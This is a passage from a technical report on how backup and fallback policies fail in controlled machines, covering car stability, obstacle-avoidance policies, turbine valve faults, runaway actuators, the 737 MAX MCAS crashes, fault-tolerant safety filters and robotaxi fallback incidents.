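Changing the steering angle by a twentieth of a degree or less was enough to make a steady turn unstable, and doubling the speed cut the critical angle by about two thirds. In a simpler model of a slippery road, the car lost stability at 20 m/s when the steering angle exceeded 0.0158 radians, or 0.9 degrees. That is a tenth of the CarSim figure for the same speed, but friction may not account for the whole difference, because Liaw and colleagues chose the low-friction settings to make the car prone to spin.

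Oh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a real car, an automated Kia Soul, on dry asphalt. They kept the front wheels turned by about 11 degrees and raised the speed setting in steps. The last column below is v²/R, calculated from their measurements.

| Speed setting | Measured speed | Turning radius | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 m/s | 9.8 m/s | 16.7 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| 12.5 m/s | 11.9 m/s | 19.5 m | 7.3 m/s² |
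| 15.0 m/s | 14.0 m/s | 24.9 m | 7.9 m/s² |
| 17.5 m/s | 15.6 m/s | 31.0 m | 7.8 m/s² |

Once the sideways acceleration levels off at about 0.8g, the circle has to widen as the car speeds up. At the highest setting the car could not sustain a steady circle, which agrees with the researchers' model of front-wheel-drive cars. Its path grew wider and less regular, so this loss of steady turning looked milder than the abrupt instability in Liaw and colleagues' simulations. The test covered only one car at one steering angle, and the car's speed controller became less accurate at higher speeds.

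A common shortcut for drawing a safe region counts a state as safe if neither the front nor the rear tyres have passed their peak grip. In the same model, with the wheels turned by 2 degrees, this region roughly matched the states from which the car returned to a steady turn. With the wheels turned by 8 degrees at high speed, the shortcut still marked out a region as safe, although the front-wheel-drive model had no stable turn that a car could realistically hold.

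These stability results all assume a fixed steering angle, and a controller that countersteers can do better. Gan and colleagues calculated the region of states from which limited steering and uneven wheel torque could still bring a car into a controlled slide. This region shrinks gradually as speed rises and grows as grip improves. A backup policy of holding the wheel still can therefore fail abruptly, while the region where a more skilful controller works shrinks only gradually. Similarly, BurnSim's backup failed when cutting the fuel would still have worked.

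### Left, right or straight into the obstacle

Steering can also fail abruptly when there is plenty of grip. If an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, a car may be able to pass it safely by moving 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right, but averaging the two manoeuvres would send the car straight into the obstacle.

If a controller's steering varies continuously with the car's position, and cars starting on the left of the road pass an obstacle on the left while cars starting on the right pass it on the right, then some starting position in between must lead to the obstacle itself. This is because a tiny change in starting position produces only a tiny change in where the car passes, so the path cannot jump from one side of the obstacle to the other. Making the steering change more sharply with position narrows the band of bad starting positions but cannot remove it. Neural networks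 normally compute continuous steering rules, so they have this problem too.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with simulated cars that started 1 centimetre left of centre, exactly in the centre and 1 centimetre right of it. A continuous policy steered round the obstacle from the two off-centre positions but violated the safety constraint near the centre. The dangerous band was less than a centimetre wide, so the policy had looked safe in the usual tests, which use a limited number of random starting positions.

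The same thing happened with a real warehouse robot, which hit a box when it started from a central position. It was moving at only 0.3 m/s, slow enough to stop within a centimetre even on a surface with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5. The robot could physically have avoided the box with ease, so the collision was a failure of the steering rule.

Zou and colleagues also prove a general theorem about starting positions that form a ring around an obstacle. The ring is like a rubber band that a continuous policy moves without tearing. If every starting position must reach an obstacle-free goal area within a set time, the whole band must end up there, where it could shrink to a point. A band that encircles the obstacle cannot get there without crossing the obstacle, so at least one starting position leads to a collision.

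On a road, cars normally approach an obstacle from one direction, so their starting positions don't surround it. A continuous policy can then be safe by always passing on the same side. For this case, Zou and colleagues prove only that a safe continuous policy cannot take the best route from every starting position if the best routes pass on different sides. Keeping to one side may mean a longer or sharper swerve, and it fails if that side is blocked.

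Stopping also avoids the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem requires every car to reach its goal in a limited time. A continuous policy can slow a car more and more as its starting position approaches the centre, and stop it completely there. This works only if the car has room to stop. At 20 m/s, moving 2 metres sideways at full grip takes about 14 metres of road at μ = 0.8, 18 metres at 0.5 and 33 metres at 0.15, ignoring the time needed to build up tyre force and straighten out again. Braking to a stop takes more road, so the car can swerve clear but cannot stop when the obstacle is 14 to 25 metres away on the dry road, 18 to 41 metres away at μ = 0.5, or 33 to 136 metres away at μ = 0.15. A slippery road therefore makes it more likely that the car has to swerve left or right.

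The remaining option is to let the controller switch deliberately. Zou and colleagues trained a network that proposes several actions and gives each a probability. The controller takes the most probable action rather than averaging the proposed actions, so its steering can jump from left to right between two neighbouring positions. This policy avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried, in simulation and on the robot.

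*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) presents an earlier version of the idea, using a simulated quadcopter whose best route switched from above an obstacle to below it. A single network predicted a path that violated the avoidance constraint, while a group of networks, each covering different cases, predicted the switch. The group's paths still sometimes grazed the obstacle, so they needed an extra margin or a separate collision check.

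A planner can also get stuck on one side without averaging. In another of Svensson and colleagues' tests, two obstacles appeared 20 and 35 metres ahead of the truck. The standard planner looked for small improvements to its previous plan and steered between the obstacles, using nearly all the available grip and leaving less clearance than required. An improved version compared many paths across the road and went to the left of both obstacles. It needed one of these alternative paths only once, in the planning step just after the obstacles appeared.

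### Which of the jumps are physical?

The drop from μ = 0.52 to μ = 0.50 changes the label from safe to unsafe, but it changes the car's motion only slightly. At μ = 0.50, the tightest circle the car can hold at 20 m/s has a radius of 81.5 metres, slightly wider than the 80-metre bend. If the car has 0.85 metres of spare room on the outside of its lane, it takes about four and a half seconds to leave the lane, and many bends end sooner. Entering 0.2 m/s slower would let it follow the bend. At μ = 0.3, it would leave the lane in about 0.9 seconds. The danger grows smoothly with the shortage of grip, at least while the tyres stay near their peak force.

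Friction can change gradually or suddenly. In *muSync-GS*, the modelled stopping distance rises from 34–43 metres when snow partly covers the road to 58–69 metres when it covers the road completely. A car that drives from asphalt onto a patch of ice loses a similar amount of grip within a few metres, and this sudden change is physical, as is the loss of a steady turn. Just beyond the critical angle, the car may depart from the turn slowly at first, but it ends up spinning or sliding, whereas it would have settled at a slightly smaller angle.

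Other road users can also make a safe action suddenly dangerous. When a vehicle moves into the left lane, a left swerve that was safe a moment ago leads to a crash, even though the friction and the car's own speed and position haven't changed. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) observes that safety in driving varies steeply with the presence or absence of other vehicles and pedestrians, and objects to exploration methods that assume it changes smoothly from one state to the next. The other vehicle moves continuously, but the change is sudden for a controller that can't see it coming or whose description of the situation leaves it out. If the right side is still clear, the car's best option is as safe as before, but a backup policy that always swerves left would now cause a crash.

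The centre-line collision in Zou and colleagues' experiments happened solely because the controller blended two good actions into a bad one. Both sides were open and there was enough grip.

Choosing from a short list of actions avoids such blending and can also take account of traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) lets a car at a junction either wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. At every step, the controller predicts where the other vehicles will be and rules out any acceleration that could lead to a collision. If none is left, the car waits. The check assumes that other drivers behave roughly as predicted. It also relies on the car being at a standstill, where it can always wait, whereas a moving car that is closer to an obstacle than its braking distance can't stop in time.

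## What happens to the fallback when a component fails?

Fallbacks such as waiting at a junction or braking to a stop depend on working sensors and actuators (the valves, motors and brakes that carry out commands). A failed part can defeat the fallback in several ways. The backup policy may need the part that broke. The broken part may keep pushing the machine towards harm, so that other parts have to overpower it. A faulty sensor may also hide a danger or trigger a protective action when there is none.

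### A fuel valve that slows down or sticks

BurnSim, the simulated gas turbine, has only one control, its fuel valve, and both the main policy and the backup policy depend on it. The calculations below use the equations from Hans and colleagues, with the amplification factor set back to 2. Their experiments did not include valve faults, which are added here.

Suppose the backup takes over at a fuel level of 0.70. Humming keeps growing at first, multiplying by 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 as the fuel falls to 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, or by 1.716 in total. It holds steady for one step at 0.50, where the fatal level is about 7.17, and then fades. The backup can therefore recover if humming is no higher than 7.17 / 1.716, or about 4.18, when it takes over.

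If wear halves the valve's speed to 0.025 a step, the fuel takes twice as long to come down, and humming grows 3.5-fold in that time. The limit on starting humming drops to about 2.05. From a level of 3, humming peaks at 5.15 and the turbine recovers if the valve is healthy, but the slow valve leads to a fatal reward on the fifth step.

A valve can also stick completely. The table starts from the lowest humming possible at each fuel level.

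| Fuel level where the valve sticks | Growth in humming per step | Steps to a fatal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40% | 13 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 23 |
| 0.55 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.50 | none | never |

At 0.55, humming rises only from 0.11 to 0.29 in the first ten steps, and after 37 steps it is still below half the fatal level. The reward is even more misleading. For the first 24 steps it stays above 1.166, the average that Hans and colleagues report for the optimal policy, so a monitor that tracked only the reward would rate a turbine that is going to fail above the best safe one.

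If a valve sticks at 0.50, humming neither grows nor fades, so the turbine never recovers from a disturbance. If drift has also raised the amplification factor from 2 to 2.1, humming grows by 5 percent a step and becomes fatal after 88 steps. With a working valve, the backup can easily handle that much drift. Neither the stuck valve nor the drift alone would have damaged an undisturbed turbine.

Changing the backup's rule cannot help here, because every version of the rule acts through the same valve. The turbine needs another way to cut the fuel, such as a separate shut-off.

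### When the broken part keeps pushing

A failed component can be more dangerous if it keeps acting than if it sticks in place. In 2021, after the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired the module's thrusters and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters on the station countered them until Nauka ran out of fuel. The incident motivated Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, to work out when the remaining actuators can overpower one that is out of control. Most earlier work on faulty actuators had assumed that they lock in place or lose strength.

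Bouvier and Ornik study linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw

Here x is the state, u contains the inputs still under control and w contains the runaway inputs, with every input between −1 and 1. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, while B and C describe the effects of u and w. The remaining actuators must be able to cancel every push that the runaway ones can produce. If they also have some push left over in every direction, they can bring the system back to its resting state from anywhere, provided that none of its own motion grows exponentially. Reaching and passing through any other chosen state also requires that none of that motion die away exponentially, because such decay would limit how far the actuators could move the system from rest.

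Suppose a platform has identical thrusters that each contribute up to 1 metre per second in either direction, and its speed is the sum of these contributions. The next table gives the top speed the controller can guarantee.

| Thrusters | All working | One dead | One running away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 3 | 3 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 4 | 4 m/s | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |

If one of two thrusters runs away, the other can only hold the platform still. With three, one working thruster cancels the runaway and the other moves the platform. A runaway thruster reduces the platform's speed by twice as much as a dead one, because it also takes a working thruster out of use.

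Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, define a general measure of this loss of speed. They divide the shortest time to reach a target with all actuators working by the shortest time when one actuator is out of control and obstructs the system as much as possible, then take the smallest ratio over all targets. The measure is 1/3 for the platform with three thrusters, so a trip can take up to three times as long. If the thrusters set the platform's acceleration instead of its speed, and it starts from rest, the measure is the square root of 1/3 and a trip takes at most about 1.7 times as long.

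They applied the measure to a drone with eight propellers, four horizontal and four vertical. After losing control of any one propeller, the drone could take ten times as long to reach a given rate of rotation and about three times as long to reach a given orientation. Only one other propeller can counteract each of the four that push the drone sideways, and it has no thrust to spare, so the drone's control of its position is not resilient to losing one of them. An ordinary drone with four propellers cannot guarantee even its orientation after losing control of one. Whether a machine can survive a failure therefore depends on what it has to do afterwards.

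In a fighter jet model that Bouvier and Ornik tested, the remaining controls could cancel the effect of any single control surface that moved uncontrollably. They could not cancel the jet's thrust vectoring, which steers by redirecting the engine exhaust and has more effect than all the control surfaces combined. Even for the control surfaces, the result holds only near the flight condition that the model describes, because some of the jet's own motion is unstable.

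For a backup policy, the main gap in this theory is that it covers whether a system eventually reaches its target, but not whether it stays safe on the way. The turbine with the slow valve would also have reached a safe fuel level, but only after the damage. Bouvier and Ornik leave the problem of avoiding dangerous places along the way for future work. They also leave nonlinear systems open, because a central proof relies on linearity. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority*, a 2025 follow-up, addresses nonlinear systems using approximations and measures resilience in terms of energy.

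The theory also assumes that sensors on every actuator measure its output in real time. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020), which looks for designs with as few spare actuators as possible, makes the same assumption and adds a mechanism that identifies the faulty actuator. Suppose the third thruster on the three-thruster platform fires uncontrollably, but the controller misidentifies the first as faulty and shuts it down. Only the second is then under control, and it can do no more than cancel the third. The platform could have kept moving if the first thruster had stayed on.

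### When a false reading triggers the protection

In BurnSim, a humming sensor that reads half the true value would make dangerous conditions look safe. At a fuel level of 0.70 and a true humming level of 5, the backup can no longer save the turbine, but the sensor would show 2.5, which is under the limit of 4.18. A sensor that reads double would trigger the backup too early and lose some power.

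A faulty fuel gauge does more harm. If the gauge sticks at 0.40, a level at which the backup adds fuel, the backup keeps adding it until the valve is almost fully open. A turbine that starts from rest receives a fatal reward after 13 steps, even though its valve and combustion chamber work perfectly. On the twelfth step the reward is still 2.08, which is excellent.

Something similar happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and mounted higher and further forward, which made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS was strictly a handling aid,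 but it worked like a backup policy because it acted automatically when a reading crossed a threshold.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before, and their installation test had not revealed the error.

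Once the crew had fully retracted the wing flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Each time the captain countered with a switch on the control column, MCAS started again. The flight recorder shows 17 of these activations in just over four minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim the nose up far enough between activations. The first officer ended up pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force while the aircraft kept descending. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 rounds of the software and the pilots trimming in opposite directions.

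The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary of the case, FAA (2020), explains how the software could override the pilots. MCAS reset whenever the pilot released the trim switch, and it could act again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of how far it had already turned. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the smaller surface that the column controls. In Bouvier and Ornik's terms, the remaining actuator could not overpower the one doing harm. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after erroneous readings from one sensor had again activated MCAS, killing all 157 people on board.

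The fallback was a pair of cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew flipped the switches, flew on and landed safely. But the crew of Flight 610 never identified the problem. KNKT found that the flight manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS, and that a warning meant to show disagreement between the two sensors did not work on this aircraft. The bad sensor also caused a stall warning and messages about conflicting airspeeds and altitudes, so a single fault looked like several.

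KNKT also found shortcomings in maintenance and in how the crew worked together. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is more direct and says investigators had immediately identified MCAS as the main contributing cause of both accidents. The two findings are compatible because the sensor error started the sequence, the software made it dangerous, and the missing information left the crew with little chance of choosing the right fallback.

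### Why two sensors may be no better than one

In Boeing's redesign, MCAS doesn't act if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle rises, and it has to stop while the elevator can still control the aircraft. According to the FAA, another monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from either.

The comparison was necessary because the aircraft's electronics could recognise only some sensor faults. They could detect a broken circuit and mark the data as invalid. But a bent vane or a badly calibrated sensor still produced an ordinary electrical signal, so the system passed on a plausible but wrong angle as valid, which is often more dangerous than a complete sensor failure.

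Two sensors protect against such a fault only if they don't fail together. When a single event disables several parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. But if one failure in 20 comes from a cause that affects both, they fail together on about one flight in 20,000, or 50 times as often. A third sensor exposed to the same cause would hardly improve that figure.

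The 737 MAX shows two ways that a single cause can affect several parts. First, Boeing found that some wires in the stabiliser's trim system did not meet the separation rules, which exist so that damage in one spot cannot affect several circuits, and it moved them apart. Second, if the same repair shop had miscalibrated both angle-of-attack sensors by 21 degrees, their readings would have matched and the new comparison would not have detected the error. Only an outside reference can reveal such an error. Before airlines could fly the aircraft again, the FAA required them to test both sensors with a fixture that holds the vane at a known angle. A shared cause can also affect more than one machine, as in the failure of a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, which the next section describes.

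Even when two sensors fail independently, a disagreement between them shows that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough for MCAS, which can switch off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A car approaching a wall still needs to brake when its distance reading is in doubt, so it cannot respond by switching off its brakes.

### Filters that allow for faulty sensors

For cases like the car, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes a safety filter that doesn't depend on one estimate of the state. It collects all the states that are plausible given the readings and a limit on how many sensors may be wrong. Then it chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the following condition in every plausible state:

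margin after the action ≥ (1 − γ) × margin now

The margin is a function that is zero or positive inside the safe region. Control theorists call it a control barrier function. γ limits the fraction of the margin that one step may use up.

The earlier car example shows why the number of sensors matters. At 20 metres per second on a dry road, the car is safe at 60 metres from the wall, but at 30 metres it must brake at once. If it has two distance sensors that read 60 and 30 metres, and one may be faulty, both distances are plausible and the filter has to brake, which is safe but may be unnecessary. With three sensors reading 60, 60 and 30 metres and at most one fault, only 60 metres is plausible, so the car can continue.

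If mud has covered two of the three sensors and made both read 60 metres when the wall is 30 metres away, the filter discards the only correct reading. A second later the car has 10 metres left but needs 25 to stop. The guarantee fails because its limit on the number of faults was too low. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) calls the general requirement sparse observability, which roughly means that enough good sensors must remain to determine the system's state after any permitted number of others have been corrupted. The result holds for any false signals on the corrupted sensors, but only if the number of corrupted sensors stays within the limit.

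Sometimes no action is safe in every plausible state. Suppose one sensor on a drone in a corridor puts it 0.2 metres from the left wall, drifting left at 1 metre per second, while another puts it 0.2 metres from the right wall, drifting right at the same speed. Avoiding the left wall takes an acceleration of at least 2.5 m/s² to the right, and avoiding the right wall takes the same acceleration to the left, so no command does both. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (2024) acknowledges this difficulty. Its method trains a neural network to serve as the barrier function and derives a set of acceptable actions for each pattern of sensor faults. An action that belongs to all the sets is safe whichever fault has occurred, but there may not be one, because a fault can shift the estimated state a long way. The drone then has to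 work out which sensor is wrong, with about 0.2 seconds before it would hit a wall. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) has the same goal for flight control when an attacker feeds false signals to the sensors.

Filters can also contain a fault elsewhere in the control system. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tests a filter on a system that a human pilot and an automatic assistant steer together. Without the filter, path-following errors in four fault scenarios were 8 to 77 percent larger than when the pilot flew alone. The worst case was an assistant that overreacted, with a gain of 35 times, and made the whole system unstable. With the filter, errors stayed within 14 percent of the pilot's own in every scenario, and in the worst case they were 13 percent smaller.

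These results are good, but the filter, which designers usually think of as a rare safeguard, was active 67 to 100 percent of the time and became the main controller. Any fault in the filter, or in a sensor it shares with the assistant, would then affect nearly every command.

A safety filter may not prevent every collision even when all components work. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) reports a simulation in which a learned policy had to move among 20 obstacles. It collided in 19.4 percent of runs without a filter and in 10.8 percent with one. Adding training that taught the policy to respect the barrier function reduced this only to 9.8 percent. The paper attributes the remaining collisions partly to the simulation's time steps and approximations, and partly to conflicts between the constraints for different obstacles when the actuators have limited strength. A failing actuator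 lowers that limit further, so a manoeuvre that just satisfied all the constraints with a healthy motor may become impossible even though the obstacles and the filter's rules have not changed.

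## What happened when robotaxis fell back in conditions their designers had not planned for?

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, its usual fallback is to stop, either where it is or after pulling over. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. A level 4 vehicle must reach this condition without human help, whereas a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over.

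Stopping is usually sensible because a stationary car cannot run into anything and no longer depends on predictions about the road ahead. Pulling over also gets the car out of the way of traffic. But how safe a stop is depends on where the car stops, and it can pull over safely only if the path to the roadside is clear.

The J3016 standard doesn't require either. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition need not have the lowest possible risk, and that J3016 disclaims any safety scope. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to set a minimum that a stop must meet before it counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not.

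### Cruise: a pullover with a person underneath

Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. After a collision, its software selected a fallback based on the type of impact. After a side impact, the car would pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 8.3 m/s, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 m/s, which Koopman says undoubtedly made her injuries much worse.

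Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. A map error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane and had no reason to pull over.

Koopman's timeline, compiled from the redacted Exponent report and a law firm's report, explains how the software lost track of her. At the point of impact, the car's body partly blocked the view of its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Unlike in the faults described earlier, the parts all worked, but the system as a whole could not recognise a person under the car.

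A different fallback limited the harm. Her body held the car back, so a front wheel spun, and the wheel slip triggered a degraded mode that slowed the car to a stop. Without that mode, the car might have continued its pullover for up to 30 metres.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already begun pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for such help, and should not move until its system has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. He suggests that heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved off so quickly. Exponent's findings don't settle whether it did.

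The evidence also conflicts with Cruise's statement that the car "unavoidably struck her". According to Exponent's analysis, braking immediately when she entered the lane would have avoided contact. She was then 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 8.2 m/s. With full braking on a dry road, a car stops from that speed in about 4.3 metres, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond.

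California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise paused its operations nationwide, updated the software and recalled 950 vehicles.

### Waymo: too many requests for help

A Waymo robotaxi treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Sometimes it also sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action at once.

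Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Such a system can fail abruptly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they handle 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. A new request then takes about seven and a half minutes to get an answer. Any such queue has a threshold, much like the one at which the gas turbine's backup policy began to amplify humming.

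Stopped cars can make the backlog harder to clear. Smith noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free the blocking cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately could take the requests in the wrong order.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested several other possible causes and labelled them speculation. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communication, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the system for assigning requests might have worked badly. Waymo later confirmed an overload, but its account doesn't rule out these other problems.

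Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, writes that Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. That figure is the size of the fleet, so it doesn't show how many cars stalled or were in the way. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that emergency workers were having to move robotaxis themselves.

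During the outage, Waymo suspended service in the area, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the cars send fewer requests as a result, the load on remote staff should fall. Waymo did not say how often the checks had prevented a dangerous crossing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change might reduce safety.

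### Baidu: more than 100 cars stopped in traffic

The robotaxis' fallback in Wuhan was apparently to stop where they were. Around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people began reporting that robotaxis had stopped across the city. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. According to the Associated Press (2026), police reported no injuries and said a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction" in more than 100 cars.

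Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message saying the driving system had malfunctioned and staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave their cars. Gioino reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

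After this kind of stop, avoiding a crash depends largely on other drivers. A driver who approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 55 metres to stop on a dry road, or about 70 metres on a wet one. If the driver notices the stopped car too late, the car can do nothing to prevent a collision. Nobody was hurt in Wuhan, but that may be due as much to the other drivers as to the fallback.

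The police did not explain the malfunction, Baidu did not immediately comment, and neither appears to have published a full account since. So many cars stopped that a shared cause is very likely, but it could have been in the software, the network or a central service. Baidu operated hundreds of cars in the city, so the reports don't show that the whole fleet stopped. It is also unclear whether the cars' software stopped them after detecting a fault or whether they could not continue. The message on the passenger's screen suggests that at least some of the system was still working.

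There is no public diagnosis, so there is no public technical remedy to assess. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that China responded a few weeks later by suspending new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which prevented companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities.

### Waymo: driving into closed freeway lanes

In Waymo's freeway incidents, the cars kept moving along an accepted path, an ordinary freeway lane or ramp, that had been closed for construction. Waymo describes the first series of incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

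In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that marked closed ramps. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed the May entries to software that had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car may have detected the zone but wrongly treated the other hazard as the greater danger. The filing doesn't specify the other hazards or how many cars had each problem.

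Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The entries resumed in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | Waymo's next step |
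|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restrict freeway driving until it had improved responses to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restrict freeway driving again and update the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Update the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stop driverless freeway trips after California's ban |

The October and November figures, from Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, count incidents, so more cars may have been involved. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the 6 November update was meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

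California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the corrective measures taken after the May incidents. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. This happened on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

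The department also mentioned an incident with California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280, but the details come mainly from a video and press reports. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes footage of a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that in such a rolling roadblock, patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes with their lights on to keep everyone behind them. The road ahead may look empty because the police have just cleared it, so a system that treats empty road as safe would misjudge the danger.

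Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the company attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping driverless cars off freeways, which avoids the dangerous conditions but does not improve how the cars handle them.

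The other recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. An officer's signal to go can stop being valid while the car cannot see the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

### When many cars fall back together

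Unlike the human drivers who also faced dark signals in San Francisco, the cars in a robotaxi fleet all depend on one company's staff, and they usually run the same software. Their fallbacks are therefore correlated, meaning that one car is more likely to need its fallback when others need theirs. The same kind of common-cause failure can disable two sensors at once.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the rest. On average 10 need help at once, and more than 20 need it less than 0.2 percent of the time, so a company that staffed for 20 would seem well prepared. If a blackout raises every car's chance of needing help to 5 percent, about 50 need help at once and the same staff fall behind. Years of ordinary service might not reveal the problem, because the cars would mostly have needed help independently of one another.

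The blackout overloaded a support service the cars shared, while in Wuhan the cars probably shared a fault. The freeway incidents were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 in Waymo's first filing happening on just two days. Identical software may have responded to the same closures in the same way, although the filing doesn't give exact locations. Seven cars making the same mistake at one closure are weaker evidence of a general problem than seven making it at different closures, but they put the people working there in more danger.

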